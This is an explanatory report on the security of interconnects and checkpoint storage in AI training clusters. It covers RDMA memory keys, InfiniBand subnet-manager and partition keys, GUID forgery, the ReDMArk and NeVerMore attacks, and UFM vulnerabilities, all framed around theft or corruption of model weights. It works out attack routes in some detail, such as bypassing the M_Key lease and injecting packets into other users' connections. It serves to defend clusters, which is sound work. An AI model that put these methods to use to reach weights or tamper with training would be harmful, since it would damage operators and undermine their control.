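# Security of high-performance interconnects and checkpoint storage in AI training clusters

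## How a training cluster moves and stores a model

An AI training cluster is a set of servers that work together to train one model. Each server holds several GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most of the arithmetic), and a fast network lets GPUs in different servers exchange results many times a second. Training produces the model's weights, or parameters, a very large set of numbers kept in GPU memory during the run. At intervals, the cluster saves the state of the run to shared storage as a checkpoint, so that training can resume from there after a hardware failure instead of starting over.

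The weights pass through links between GPUs, network adapters, switches and storage servers. The links, adapters and switches that connect the machines make up the fabric. Much of this technology comes from supercomputing, where designers put speed first and assumed that everyone on the network was authorized to be there. That assumption is a particular problem for weights, because someone who copies them can run the model without paying for its training. Someone who can interfere with the traffic may also corrupt or stop the training run.

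Suppose a developer trains a model of 1 trillion parameters on 1,024 servers, each with eight GPUs and one network port per GPU, for a total of 8,192 GPUs. Each port carries 400 gigabits per second (Gb/s), or 50 gigabytes per second (GB/s), so each server can send 400 GB/s. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the weights alone occupy 2 terabytes. A checkpoint is usually larger because it also holds the optimizer's state. An intruder with access to all the weights and a single port at full speed would need 40 seconds to move them.

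Clusters of this size are ordinary commercial products. *Network Fabrics*, the networking chapter of NVIDIA's April 2026 reference design for servers with eight Rubin GPUs, covers clusters of up to 9,216 GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). The ports in the example are a little dated. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* lists the current adapter at 800 Gb/s, which would cut the 40 seconds to 20.

### The networks of a cluster

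A cluster has several networks, and they differ in speed, in purpose and in who can reach them.

| Network | What it joins | Usual technology | What it carries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU-to-GPU | GPUs in one server or rack | NVLink | Slices of the model, partial results |
| Compute | Servers | InfiniBand or RoCE | Gradients, partial results, sometimes weights |
| Storage | Servers and storage systems | RoCE or InfiniBand | Training data, checkpoints |
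| Management | Administrators, schedulers and the control ports of every device | Ethernet | Commands, logins, logs |

NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs, is the shortest of these and by far the fastest. In the example cluster it connects the eight GPUs in a server, while in newer systems it connects GPUs across a rack. NVIDIA's DGX SuperPOD reference architecture (2025) describes a GB200 system in which 18 compute trays hold four GPUs each, and nine trays of NVLink switches let each of the 72 GPUs access the others' memory directly. For the later Vera Rubin rack, also with 72 GPUs, NVIDIA gives a total NVLink bandwidth of 260 terabytes per second, or about 3.6 TB/s per GPU, counting both directions, compared with 0.1 TB/s each way for the network adapter of the same generation.

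The compute network connects GPUs that are beyond NVLink's reach. It usually has two layers of switches. Servers plug into leaf switches, and spine switches connect the leaf switches to each other. NVIDIA's Rubin design groups 72 servers and puts the GPUs in the same position in each server on a shared "rail", so traffic between them crosses only one switch. All other traffic goes through the spine.

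NVIDIA's GB200 design keeps the storage network independent of the compute network. NVIDIA says it did this for performance, and the security benefit is a by-product.

Management traffic uses two separate networks. The in-band network carries logins, job scheduling and software installation, and connects the cluster to outside code repositories, software registries and data sources. The out-of-band network reaches the control port of every device, including the baseboard management controllers, small computers that can restart a server even when its operating system is down. Both of NVIDIA's recent networking chapters note that ordinary users don't need access to these ports.

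How separate these networks are depends on the design. In NVIDIA's design for B300 servers, described in *Network Fabrics*, both management networks share one physical Ethernet network and are separated by VXLAN, which wraps each packet in an outer packet carrying a segment number. The Rubin design does the same with storage and in-band management traffic, but the separation begins in the server, on a network card with its own processors. This kind of separation holds only as long as the operator controls the switches and cards that apply the segment numbers.

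### One training step and one save

The example model does not fit on one GPU, so the training software splits it into slices. In each training step, the GPUs run a batch of data through the model, compare the output with the target, and compute a gradient for each parameter, which indicates how to change that parameter slightly to reduce the error. GPUs that hold parts of the same layer exchange partial results over NVLink. GPUs that worked on different data must combine their gradients across servers before updating the weights. In some layouts, each GPU stores only a slice of the weights and fetches the rest when it needs them, so weights also cross the network at every step. In other layouts, only gradients and partial results move between GPUs.

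A slice bound for another server leaves GPU memory over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a server, and arrives at the network adapter. The adapter splits it into packets and sends them to a leaf switch, which forwards them, sometimes through the spine, to the other server's leaf switch. The second server's adapter then writes the data over PCIe into the memory of the receiving GPU. With GPUDirect, NVIDIA's set of methods for such transfers, the data bypasses the memory of both host processors. Some switches also take part in the computation. NVIDIA's *Security Overview and Guidelines* for InfiniBand describes a feature called SHARP that moves part of the combining work into the switch. A switch must be able to read gradients to add them up, which limits how far an operator can encrypt the traffic from end to end.

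To save a checkpoint, the servers together copy every slice of the model out of GPU memory, usually into host memory first, and send it through the storage adapter and the storage switches to a parallel file system, which spreads each file over many storage servers. Seventy-two of the example servers can send 28.8 TB/s into the compute network, but the Rubin design provides only 400 GB/s of storage bandwidth for the same number of servers. Partly because of this gap, the GB200 design calls for storage software that caches reads and writes in each server's own memory and flash drives. Parts of a checkpoint may therefore remain on the compute servers after the save.

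### Remote direct memory access

In ordinary networking, the receiving machine's operating system inspects each arriving packet, decides which program should have it and copies the contents into that program's memory. At 50 GB/s per port, this would take up most of the processor's time. With remote direct memory access (RDMA), one machine's network adapter reads or writes another machine's memory, and the adapter at the far end handles the request in hardware without involving the processor. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) reports delays on the order of microseconds at speeds above 100 Gb/s.

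Software still has to set up the connection. As *Noisy Neighbor* (2025) describes it, a program sets aside a region of memory and registers it with the adapter, which can then find the region without the processor's help. Registration produces a memory key (R_Key), a 32-bit value that a remote machine must present to read or write the region. The program also creates a queue pair, which serves as its end of the connection. The pair has a 24-bit number and consists of one queue for outgoing work and one for incoming. The two machines then exchange their queue pair numbers, memory addresses and memory keys. In *Bedrock*, a design for RDMA defences inside network switches, Xing, Hsu and colleagues say that the usual software libraries make this exchange over an unencrypted connection, although a program can supply a secure one.

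A protection domain ties a group of queue pairs to a group of memory regions. A region's key works only on queue pairs in the same domain, and the adapter drops any request that uses the key on another queue pair.

Data can now move in two ways. In a two-sided transfer, the receiving program has prepared a buffer and takes part in the exchange. In a one-sided read or write, the machine that starts the transfer names an address in the other machine's memory. The target's adapter carries out the request if the queue pair exists, the key matches a registered region, and the address lies inside that region. Otherwise, it drops the request and does not tell the application. In either case, the target's processor receives no notice of the request.

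RDMA is fast because requests bypass the server's software, and this has two consequences for security. First, anyone who holds a valid memory key and the matching address can read or write that region of memory with no further authentication, as *An RDMA-First Object Storage System with SmartNIC Offload* (2025) points out. Second, misuse can be hard to detect and trace. *A Double-Edged Sword* (2019) explains that when many clients can read and write a server's data, one of them can read other clients' data or plant false data without the server detecting it, and it is then hard to establish who was responsible. Xing and colleagues make the same point about audit logs, since a server's software cannot record requests that it never handles.

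### InfiniBand and RoCE

Training clusters run RDMA over two kinds of network. One of them, InfiniBand, has its own switches and addressing system. A central program, the subnet manager, discovers every device, assigns addresses, sets up routes and sorts the machines into partitions. Each data packet carries a 16-bit partition key (P_Key), and adapters and switches discard packets with the wrong key. NVIDIA's security guide describes this central control as a strength, because a host cannot choose its own partition and devices can require a management key before they accept new settings. The subnet manager sends its instructions over the same links as the data.

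RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet) runs InfiniBand's transport protocol over Ethernet. Version 2, the one in general use, puts the InfiniBand transport packet inside UDP and IP, the protocols of ordinary data networks, so that Ethernet switches can route it. RoCE has no subnet manager. Operators divide a RoCE network with Ethernet methods such as VXLAN and manage it much as they manage the rest of their data centre.

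Buyers choose between InfiniBand and RoCE largely on performance and cost. Oracle, which added InfiniBand to its cloud after years of running large RoCE clusters, cites InfiniBand's delay of about 500 nanoseconds per switch and its credit-based flow control at each hop. The choice determines how an attacker can get onto the network and move through it. It makes little difference to memory access, because both use the same queue pairs and memory keys and neither encrypts packets by default. Each packet carries a checksum to catch transmission errors, but the method of calculating it is public, so it does not stop an attacker from forging packets.

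### Why the designers trusted the network

More than 180 companies joined in August 1999 to develop InfiniBand. In *A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks*, Schmitt (2019) traces the project to processors becoming too fast for memory and networks to supply them with data quickly enough. The designers intended InfiniBand for networks inside data centres, logically separate from the Internet, and Schmitt gives this as the reason they left out packet encryption. The choice was defensible at the time because one organisation usually owned all the machines and knew its users, and every software check would have reduced the speed for which it had bought the equipment. Oracle describes the setting as often multi-user but not adversarial.

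In shared clouds, RDMA networks no longer serve a single owner. *RoCE BALBOA* (Heer, Ramhorst and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of up to 70% for RDMA's share of cloud network traffic. Customers who know nothing of each other may use the same switches, and sometimes the same adapter. Oracle responded on its RoCE clusters by keeping authentication off the back-end network and enforcing isolation in the network itself, without relying on software on the customer's server.

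A private training cluster is harder to judge. It still has one owner, while much of the research on RDMA attacks assumes a public cloud with hostile customers, so the findings do not automatically apply. But the weights of a leading model are worth stealing, whereas users of a scientific supercomputer had limited reason to steal each other's simulations. The weights are also small enough to move in under a minute. And the cluster is not really closed, because staff run new code on it every day and its in-band network brings in software and data from outside.

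### Four attacker positions

What an attacker can do depends mostly on what they already control.

A **local user** runs unprivileged code on one of the servers. This may be a person with an account, malware inside a software package, or an AI agent working with a user's permissions. A local user cannot forge raw packets or listen to other people's traffic, but can open RDMA connections, which may be enough to do harm. *NeVerMore* (2022) reports that an unprivileged user could insert requests into any RDMA connection on the same server's adapter, including those belonging to the operating system's kernel. In slides on this work, Taranov calls remote storage the most dangerous case.

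**Host root** means full control of a server's operating system. An attacker with root can read whatever the server holds, which in the example includes its slices of the model, and can send packets with forged headers. A customer who rents a whole machine from a cloud provider has root access from the start and does not need to break in. Some protections remain. According to NVIDIA's guide, the adapter's memory key check is built into the silicon, and root cannot turn it off. The check protects a server's memory against requests from other machines, but not if the attacker has taken over a machine that holds valid keys. Xing and colleagues treat a compromised RDMA client as a separate threat because the attacker can silently send data from it to other machines.

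An **in-network attacker** controls a link or a switch, and can read or change any unencrypted data that passes through it, including memory keys. *ReDMArk* (Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues, 2021) examines this kind of attacker along with attackers on the servers. Taranov, Rothenberger and colleagues, who propose an encrypted form of RDMA called sRDMA, note that by altering packets bound for memory pages that contain program code, an attacker can run their own code on the target.

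A **compromised manager** is software that configures the fabric or the storage system and that an attacker controls. Examples are the subnet manager, a file system's administration service, and the program that runs the NVLink switches. The attacker often has no check to defeat, because the manager sets the rules that the other devices enforce. It can redraw partitions, change routes or grant itself permission to read a directory. Bedrock does not protect against this, because its defences run in the switches and it treats the network and server infrastructure as trusted.

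## The subnet manager and its keys in InfiniBand

An InfiniBand device can do very little until the subnet manager configures it with management packets. An attacker who can send management packets that devices accept has most of the powers of a compromised subnet manager without breaking into the manager's machine. InfiniBand has several checks against this, but an administrator has to turn most of them on.

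### How a manager takes over a fabric

The subnet manager discovers the network by starting with the device at the other end of its own cable and working outwards. The switches have no forwarding tables yet, so each discovery packet carries a list of the ports it should leave by. An agent in every device replies with the device's type and its GUID, a 64-bit identifier that the manufacturer assigns. The manager then gives each port a 16-bit local address and calculates the shortest paths. *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking* (Schmitt, Graham et al., 2019) explains that switches make no routing decisions themselves and that the manager sends them their forwarding tables. The manager also fills in each port's table of partitions.

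After this setup, the manager sweeps the fabric periodically to find machines that have restarted and links that have failed. Devices can alert it between sweeps with messages called traps. According to NVIDIA's *Security in InfiniBand*, all this traffic goes to queue pair 0 and has its own virtual lane, a separate channel on the same cable.

Only one manager may be active at a time. When several start together, the one with the highest priority becomes master, and ties go to the one with the lowest GUID. The rest stand by and poll the master to detect a failure. Neither value proves that a manager is legitimate, because whoever installs the software chooses its priority.

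Schmitt showed in 2019 how an attacker could force a change of master subnet manager. He used a standard diagnostic tool to make a switch disable the port of the master's machine, so that a standby could take over. This appeared to take at least ten seconds, and the attacker could re-enable the port afterwards. Because such tools can affect the whole fabric from any node, Schmitt considers every node critical.

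### What a false manager could change

In the example cluster, a false subnet manager could rewrite forwarding tables to send unencrypted gradients and weights through a switch or port the attacker controls. It could also put a server into another partition or disable ports. Because the servers combine their gradients at every step, losing a few ports can hold up the whole run.

Some changes would be harder to notice. Schmitt points out that an attacker could change how a link's capacity is divided among virtual lanes, and so slow chosen traffic without stopping it. A false manager could also install its own management keys, and the devices would then reject the real manager. Each adapter would still check memory keys, but those travel unencrypted in the packets that the false manager can redirect.

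### The management key

Each adapter port and each switch holds a 64-bit management key (M_Key) and should accept settings only from a manager that includes this key in its packets. If the key does not match, the device drops the packet and can send a trap.

NVIDIA describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens that are not used in cryptographic operations. A device checks a key only by comparing two numbers, so anyone who sees a valid packet has the key. *Security Enhancement in InfiniBand Architecture*, an early study by Lee, Kim and Yousif from Texas A&M University and Intel, warns that the M_Key "controls almost everything in a subnet" and is sent as plain text.

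The protection the key gives depends on a setting with four levels. At level 0, any host may read a device's settings without a key, and the reply includes the M_Key. Level 1 also allows this but returns zero in place of the key. At levels 2 and 3, the device does not answer requests that lack the key. This hides the layout of the fabric from an attacker, but the administrator's diagnostic tools also need the keys to work.

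Guessing a random M_Key is impractical. There are 2^64 possible values, or about 1.8 × 10^19, and trying them all at 100 million a second would take about 5,800 years. Even that rate is generous to the attacker, because at 256 bytes per management packet it would fill half of a 400 Gb/s port. Schmitt's fastest flood of test messages, from ten programs on two hosts, produced 582,000 packets a second. At that rate, trying every value would take about a million years.

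The key also has a lease period, which lets a fabric recover when its manager fails and nobody has the keys. A device that receives a wrong key reports it and waits for the manager to respond. If the manager doesn't respond before the lease expires, the device stops enforcing the key, and another manager can configure it. The default lease is 60 seconds, according to *Security Features*, a chapter of the manual for NVIDIA's fabric management software. A lease of zero never expires, but when each port has its own key, the software replaces zero with 60 seconds.

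An attacker could therefore get past the M_Key by sending a wrong key and keeping the manager from responding for a minute. Schmitt's method of doing this should fail where M_Keys are in force, because the switch would reject the request to disable the port. Flooding the manager might also work. Lee and colleagues list it among the attacks that their proposals do not stop, since management packets reach the manager from any partition. Neither study tested whether a flood could keep the manager from responding until the lease expired.

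### How the keys leak

Since guessing fails, an attacker's best chance is to find a key. An attacker inside the network can read M_Keys from passing management packets. Giving each port its own key limits the damage, because a key captured on its way to one server does not work on another. But a tap on the link next to the manager would capture every device's keys as the manager swept the fabric.

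The manager also writes its keys to files. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Security*, a 2023 chapter in the manual for a diagnostic tool, explains that administrators can point the tool to the manager's directory of key files or type in a key. One of its examples reads the files from a directory for temporary files. An attacker could steal keys from any such copy, and one who gets the whole set can configure any device on the fabric. The stricter protection levels make these copies more likely, since the tools cannot work without them.

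Another weakness is how the manager creates separate keys. It can calculate each port's M_Key by applying a hash function, a one-way calculation, to the port's GUID and one secret in the configuration file. GUIDs are not secret, so anyone who reads that file can work out the M_Key of every port, including ports that the operator adds later. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* for securing an InfiniBand network say that the manager also uses this secret for its diagnostic, congestion-control and node-to-node keys if the administrator does not set another.

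An attacker without the file might recover the secret from a single captured key. They could combine candidate secrets with the port's GUID on their own hardware until a result matched the key, without sending anything to the fabric. If each GPU could calculate a billion hashes a second, the example cluster's 8,192 GPUs would need about 26 days to try all 2^64 secrets. A second captured key would rule out false matches. A secret that a person had made up could take much less time to find.

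The remedy is to let the subnet manager generate keys from random data and replace them regularly. NVIDIA recommends a new set every 24 hours and allows intervals as short as ten minutes. Renewal works only on devices that can hold two keys at once. It makes a key captured last week useless, but the manager writes each new set to the same files, so an intruder who can still read its disk can get the new keys too.

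### Deciding which managers may compete

Two settings protect the election of the subnet manager. The subnet manager key (SM_Key) is a value that all legitimate managers share and check when one hands over to another. The other setting is a list of permitted GUIDs, and the active manager ignores takeover requests from any manager not on it. The list is weak on its own because an attacker may be able to forge a GUID. If the SM_Key is random, the attacker would also need to obtain the key.

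Both checks take place between managers. A false manager that skipped the election and sent settings straight to the devices would have to get past the M_Key instead. This could happen in practice, because Schmitt found that switch software from Mellanox, the InfiniBand maker NVIDIA later bought, had an option to ignore the election rules and try to manage the fabric anyway.

### Partitions between tenants

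A partition key (P_Key) uses 15 of its 16 bits to identify the partition and the remaining bit to mark the port as a full or limited member. Two ports can communicate if they share a partition and at least one is a full member. An operator can therefore make a storage server a full member and its clients limited members, so that each client can reach the server but not the other clients.

A P_Key has only 15 bits, or 32,768 possible values, so it is too easy to guess to serve as a secret. Its protection comes from the subnet manager's control of the P_Key tables. An application can only choose a key from its own port's table. If an attacker manages to forge packets, the switch port connected to the server can still block them, provided the operator has enabled partition checks in the switches.

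The InfiniBand standard requires the receiving adapter to check partition keys but makes the check optional in switches, so packets with invalid keys can cross the whole fabric before an adapter drops them. In a 16-node simulation by Lee and colleagues, a single attacker sending such packets added as much as 50 microseconds to the roughly 5 microseconds that high-priority traffic otherwise waited to enter the network. Filtering at the switch nearest the sender eliminated the added delay.

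The researchers also proposed turning on the filter only after a trap reported an invalid key. Outside attack periods, average delay was 13.65 microseconds with this method and 14.19 with permanent filtering, so permanent filtering added little delay. However, the simulated links ran at 2.5 Gb/s, 160 times slower than those in the example cluster.

Every port belongs to the default partition so that the subnet manager can communicate with every node. If all the servers are full members of this partition, they can communicate with each other through it, whatever other partitions the operator has set up. NVIDIA's guidelines therefore make the management servers full members and all other nodes limited members.

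Partition checks do not apply to subnet management packets, because the manager has to reach a device before it can assign the device to any partitions. A tenant confined to one partition may therefore still be able to send management packets to the whole fabric, so other protections have to block those packets.

### Forged identities

The subnet manager assigns partitions by GUID, so a server that takes another's GUID may also receive its partitions. Warren (2012) showed in *InfiniBand Primer and Basic Fabric Attacks*, a paper for the SANS Institute, that a server can take another's GUID. After he rewrote the GUIDs in an adapter's firmware to match those of another machine and restarted the attacking machine, the manager accepted it under the victim's identity. In his scenario, the attacker wanted access to file systems or databases that only the victim could use.

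The attack required the victim to be offline, because the manager logged a fatal error if the same GUID appeared twice. Schmitt considered this requirement unrealistic, since an attacker would usually need access to the victim to shut it down, though he allowed that a denial-of-service attack might take it offline. He also tried and failed to forge the local address that the manager assigns, first by editing a system file and then through InfiniBand's programming interface.

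NVIDIA's current subnet manager detects duplicate GUIDs and leaves the devices that report them unconfigured. This prevents impersonation but lets an attacker cut off a server by copying its GUID. A compromised adapter can also identify itself as a switch and send the manager false information about the fabric.

The full remedy is a fixed topology file, which lists what the manager should find on each switch port: the neighbour's GUID, port number and type, and whether the link should be active. The manager compares the fabric with the file at each sweep. A copied GUID on the wrong port fails the comparison, and so does an unknown machine. Schmitt had found no way for the open-source manager he examined to keep new hosts off the network. Someone must update the file for every new cable or adapter, which is a regular task in a cluster with 8,192 server ports. A compromised manager could also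 change the file.

### Blocking management packets at the server

An operator can also stop false management packets at their source. NVIDIA's adapters include a firewall that prevents a server from sending or receiving anything on queue pair 0. A server behind it cannot take part in elections, trigger the M_Key lease with wrong keys, or flood the manager with subnet management packets.

The firewall matters most when customers rent whole machines and have root access. Root users could turn the firewall off, so a second setting, Secure Host, locks the adapter's configuration. The operator has to enable the firewall on every server that does not run a manager, because an attacker could send packets from any server that was missed. The firewall also relies on the adapter's firmware, which Warren altered in 2012, and it does not stop an in-network attacker, who can send packets without going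 through the adapter.

### Keys for in-switch aggregation

SHARP, the feature that adds up gradients inside switches, has its own aggregation manager and two kinds of key. The AM_Key protects the instructions that the manager sends to switches and adapters. A separate random key for each job protects the messages that these devices exchange to set up the job. Without these keys, an attacker might be able to alter how a job's gradients are combined and corrupt the training run. The 2023 diagnostic manual lists the AM_Key's default as zero. According to NVIDIA's guidelines, setting the AM_Key also turns on the job keys.

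### Flaws in the management software

Most of these protections depend on the security of the machine that runs the subnet manager. In many NVIDIA clusters, this machine runs Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), which combines the subnet manager with a web interface and a programming interface for administrators. An attacker who takes over a UFM server may not need to get around any of the keys, because the server holds them.

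*CVE-2024-0130*, a December 2024 entry in the database of Croatia's response team, CERT.hr, records a flaw in how UFM authenticated requests on its Ethernet management interface. An attacker with access to an adjacent network could exploit it without an account to gain higher privileges or tamper with data. The entry gives the flaw a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. The UAE Cyber Security Council listed UFM Enterprise versions 6.15 to 6.17 as affected and 6.18.0 as fixed, and NVIDIA's *Bug Fixes in This Release* confirms the fix.

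More flaws became public on 25 August 2026. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-24170* (2026) describes another authentication failure, this time in the web interface, that could let an attacker run code. This flaw also scores 8.8. The description refers to a logged-in user, but the score assumes an attacker with no privileges, so operators should plan for an attacker who has not logged in. *CVE-2026-24169* (2026), from Spain's national response team INCIBE-CERT, describes a flaw in the plugin management interface that could let a user with few privileges inject code.

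Two less severe flaws, each with a score of 6.8, require administrator rights to exploit. Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24168* describes one in the interface to the diagnostic tool, and its *CVE-2026-24167* describes the other in user management. They still matter because an operator may let someone manage the fabric without giving them control of the server's operating system. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) lists multiple versions and models of UFM as affected.

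The two flaws with the most serious scores are rated as exploitable from an adjacent network, so separating the management network is important. If an ordinary server in the cluster can reach UFM's web interface, an attacker could use these flaws to bypass the fabric's own checks.

### What an administrator has to turn on

NVIDIA's guidelines leave many of these protections to the administrator, so a fabric that works well may still lack them.

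| Protection | What it prevents | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Separate M_Key per port | Configuration by other hosts | Administrator enables it |
| M_Key lease | Permanent lockout after a manager fails | 60 seconds by default |
| Regular key renewal | Use of old captured keys | Administrator chooses an interval |
| SM_Key and list of managers | Takeover by a false manager | Administrator sets both |
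| Limited default membership | Contact between servers in the default partition | Administrator sets it |
| Fixed topology file | Forged GUIDs and device types | Administrator supplies and updates it |
| Management-packet firewall | False management packets from servers | Administrator enables it on each server |
| Address check on queries | Queries under a false address | On by default |
| Restrictions on untrusted queries | Excessive or sensitive requests | Off by default |

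The last two rows concern the subnet administrator, a service that runs beside the manager and answers questions about routes and available services.

NVIDIA warns that UFM may overwrite the M_Key settings in the subnet manager's own configuration file when UFM starts, so the administrator has to change them in UFM's file. Removing UFM without first turning off separate port keys can leave a new installation unable to manage the fabric.

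### How RoCE networks do the same work

A RoCE network has no subnet manager to impersonate and no M_Key to steal. According to Schmitt's comparison of the two technologies, each Ethernet switch discovers its neighbours independently. To change the network's configuration, an attacker usually has to log in to a switch or take over the software the operator uses to configure the switches. A stolen login may affect only one switch, but taking over central configuration software can give an attacker much the same reach as taking over a subnet manager.

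VLAN tags, the Ethernet counterpart of P_Keys, allow about 4,000 segments and VXLAN about 16 million, compared with 32,768 InfiniBand partitions. As with P_Keys, the numbers are not secret, and the separation depends on who assigns them. Root on a server can choose another segment if the server's operating system adds the number and the switch accepts it, but not if the switch assigns the segment by the port where traffic enters. Oracle avoids this problem by isolating customers in the network.

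Identities are also easier to fake on Ethernet. Root can change a network card's address with one software command, whereas Warren had to rewrite firmware and restart the machine to do this on InfiniBand. An Ethernet switch that does not know where an address is may send the traffic to several ports, while an InfiniBand switch follows the routes the subnet manager sets. A RoCE operator therefore has to add rules that tie addresses to ports.

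Because the switches enforce the separation between tenants, their software is a target. An attacker who controls a RoCE switch can move a port into another tenant's segment without any further key. NVIDIA's February *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced fixes to the configuration software in two of its switch operating systems, NVOS and Cumulus Linux, the latter of which runs on Ethernet switches.

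## How RDMA checks a request, and why the checks fail

The subnet manager and the switches determine which machines can reach each other. The receiving adapter decides on its own whether to act on a packet. It compares numbers in the packet with numbers in its tables. These comparisons catch transmission errors and stray packets, but they don't prove who sent the packet. *ReDMArk*, which Rothenberger and colleagues published in 2021, and *NeVerMore*, a later paper from the same group at ETH Zurich, show what an attacker can do by supplying the right numbers.

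### The checks in order

The adapter first recalculates the packet's two checksums. It then searches its table of open connections for one that matches both the sender's network address and the queue pair number in the packet. If it finds one, it compares the packet's sequence number, a 24-bit count of the packets sent so far, with the number it expects next.

In a two-sided transfer, the checks end there, and the adapter copies the contents into the buffer the receiving program has prepared. A one-sided read or write must also pass checks on its memory key and address.

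| Check | What the adapter compares | Who can pass it |
|---|---|---|
| Checksums | The packet's values with its own calculation | Anyone, because the method is public |
| Route and queue pair number (24 bits) | The sender's address and the target number with its connection table | Anyone who can send from a connected machine's address and knows the number |
| Sequence number (24 bits) | The packet's number with its own counter | Anyone who knows or guesses the count |
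| Memory key (32 bits) | The key with a registered region and the queue pair's protection domain | Anyone who has or guesses the key |
| Address range | The requested addresses with the limits of the region | Anyone who knows where the region lies |

All of these numbers travel unencrypted, so an in-network attacker can copy them from passing packets. Other attackers have to guess or predict them.

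An attacker can keep guessing the sequence number, because a packet with the wrong one does not disturb the connection. But if a request passes the sequence check and then refers to invalid memory, the resulting error breaks the connection.

### How long guessing takes

Suppose an attacker can send 100 million packets a second, which a 400 Gb/s port could carry if each packet is at most 500 bytes. If the attacker lacks only the sequence number, trying all 2^24 (about 16.8 million) possibilities takes 0.17 seconds. If the queue pair number is also unknown, trying all 2^48 combinations takes 33 days. Adding a random 32-bit memory key raises the time to about 380 million years, even if the attacker already knows the address. On average, a search succeeds in half these times.

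The last figure underestimates the attacker's difficulty, because wrong memory keys would break the connection long before the search ended. Random identifiers would therefore protect well against an attacker who could not read the traffic.

Predictable identifiers eliminate most of this search. If the attacker can narrow the queue pair number to 1,000 candidates, trying each with every sequence number takes less than three minutes. If the memory key also has 1,000 candidates, the search takes about two days, ignoring broken connections.

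### ReDMArk

Taranov's slides (2021) list four attacker models, ten vulnerabilities, six working attacks and eight mitigations from ReDMArk. In one of the attacker models, which NeVerMore later reused, the attacker has root on a machine that is not at either end of the victim's connection. This attacker can forge packets but cannot read the victim's traffic.

Taranov and Rothenberger list the ten vulnerabilities in the notes to their published test code.

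| Vulnerability | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|
| Memory keys are not random enough | There are fewer keys to try |
| The key generator starts in a fixed state | Keys can repeat after a restart |
| Users share a key generator | An attacker's own keys hint at other people's |
| Memory regions lie next to each other | One address helps to predict others |
| Queue pair numbers count upwards | One number reveals its neighbours |
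| Sequence numbers start at a fixed value | New connections are easier to attack |
| Attack detection is limited | Failed attempts may go unnoticed |
| Packets have no encryption or authentication | Anyone on the path can read keys and forge requests |
| All queue pairs share a protection domain | One client can use another client's key |
| Implicit on-demand paging | One key can cover a program's entire memory |

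Some of these weaknesses are faults in particular adapters, and others come from the protocol or from how programs use it. The sixth should mainly affect programs that set up their own connections, because the usual connection manager chooses a random starting number.

Memory keys should be the hardest of the identifiers to guess, but ReDMArk found weak key generators in existing adapters. Some gave the same key to the first memory region registered after every restart. Storage software often starts when the machine boots, so it may get the same key each time.

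Software versions of RDMA can have a similar problem. In *RDMA/rxe*, a patch to the Linux driver that runs RoCE without a special adapter, Matsuda (2022) explains that the driver increased the key each time a program registered a region. The patch dealt with the counter running into a range reserved for other keys. Because the driver does the adapter's work in software, this example is not evidence of how hardware adapters generate keys.

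ReDMArk describes six attacks. The first injects packets by impersonating one end of a connection. The second sends invalid requests to push a connection into an error state, and the third reads or writes memory without permission. Two others use up resources, either to prevent new connections or to slow existing ones. The last uses RDMA to help with other attacks.

The attack on memory is the most worrying for model weights. Suppose a server in the example cluster holds weights for several clients and puts all their connections in one protection domain. A malicious client already knows the queue pair and sequence numbers for its own connection, so it needs only another client's memory key and address to request that client's weights. The server's adapter would then send them to the attacker.

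An attacker testing 100 million keys a second could try every 32-bit key in 43 seconds if wrong keys didn't break the connection. If each wrong key did break it and reconnecting took a millisecond, the search would take about 50 days and leave a long series of failed connections. An attacker who could predict the key would avoid both the delay and the failures.

ReDMArk's injection attack required root, worked on RoCE but not on InfiniBand, and failed when the operator protected the connection with IPsec, a standard for encrypting and authenticating network traffic. *NeVerMore* removed all three limits for an attacker who shares an adapter with the victim.

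### Injecting packets without privileges

Operating systems normally deny ordinary users access to raw packets, which prevents them from injecting packets into each other's connections. InfiniBand adapters do not offer raw access even to privileged users, so forging native InfiniBand packets had seemed impossible. NeVerMore showed that an attacker could have the adapter build a suitable packet instead of forging one.

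The attack combines two weaknesses. First, RDMA packets contain the destination's queue pair number but not the sender's. The designers considered this enough because a connection has only two ends and the receiver stores the sender's number during setup. Second, a program can set up a queue pair manually and choose its destination, and none of the tested adapters checked whether another local queue pair already had the same destination.

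An attacker on the victim's server can therefore create a second queue pair that points to the victim's partner. The local adapter gives the attacker's packets the correct network address, destination number and checksums. Once the sequence number matches, the receiver cannot distinguish them from the victim's packets. Creating the second queue pair sends no messages over the network, so the receiver has little chance of detecting it in advance.

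The attacker still needs two numbers, and one of them, the queue pair number, was easy to predict. The study covered 31 adapters of five models: Mellanox's ConnectX-3, ConnectX-5 and ConnectX-6 Dx, and two from Broadcom. All five models assigned queue pair numbers in sequence and started from a fixed value after a restart. An attacker could therefore open a new queue pair and use its number to estimate those of earlier connections.

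The researchers found the sequence number by trying every value. On a 25 Gb/s ConnectX-6 Dx, this took 1.6 seconds, about an eighth of the time ReDMArk's tool needed. They sent about 10 million packets a second, a tenth of the rate in the calculation above.

When the receiver accepts a forged packet, it advances its sequence counter, so it drops the victim's next packet as a duplicate. This can disrupt the victim's program or break its connection. But after an attacker has gone through all the sequence numbers, the counter returns to its starting value, and the victim may not notice anything.

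Replies to injected requests go to the victim's queue pair, and the researchers' own queue pairs never received any acknowledgments. An injected read should therefore deliver its data to the victim, which limits the attack's use for theft. Injection threatens the accuracy and availability of data more directly than its secrecy.

An attacker on a third machine must also pass the route check by taking over the address of one end of the connection. On RoCE, an attacker with root access can assign the victim's IP address to their own adapter. On InfiniBand, Schmitt had failed to forge a local address, but NeVerMore did so with root access and a standard diagnostic tool. The subnet manager restored the correct address, but this could take several seconds, long enough for the attack to begin.

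### NVIDIA's claim about hardware

NVIDIA's security guide for InfiniBand presents it as a strength that the transport runs in hardware and gives software no access to the protocol. NeVerMore does not contradict this in a narrow sense, because the unprivileged attacker never writes a packet header and the adapter builds every packet according to the protocol's rules.

Software still chooses a queue pair's destination and starting sequence number, and the receiver relies on both, so the claim does not show that software cannot impersonate another connection. To keep users apart, the hardware would also have to check whether a user was entitled to that destination.

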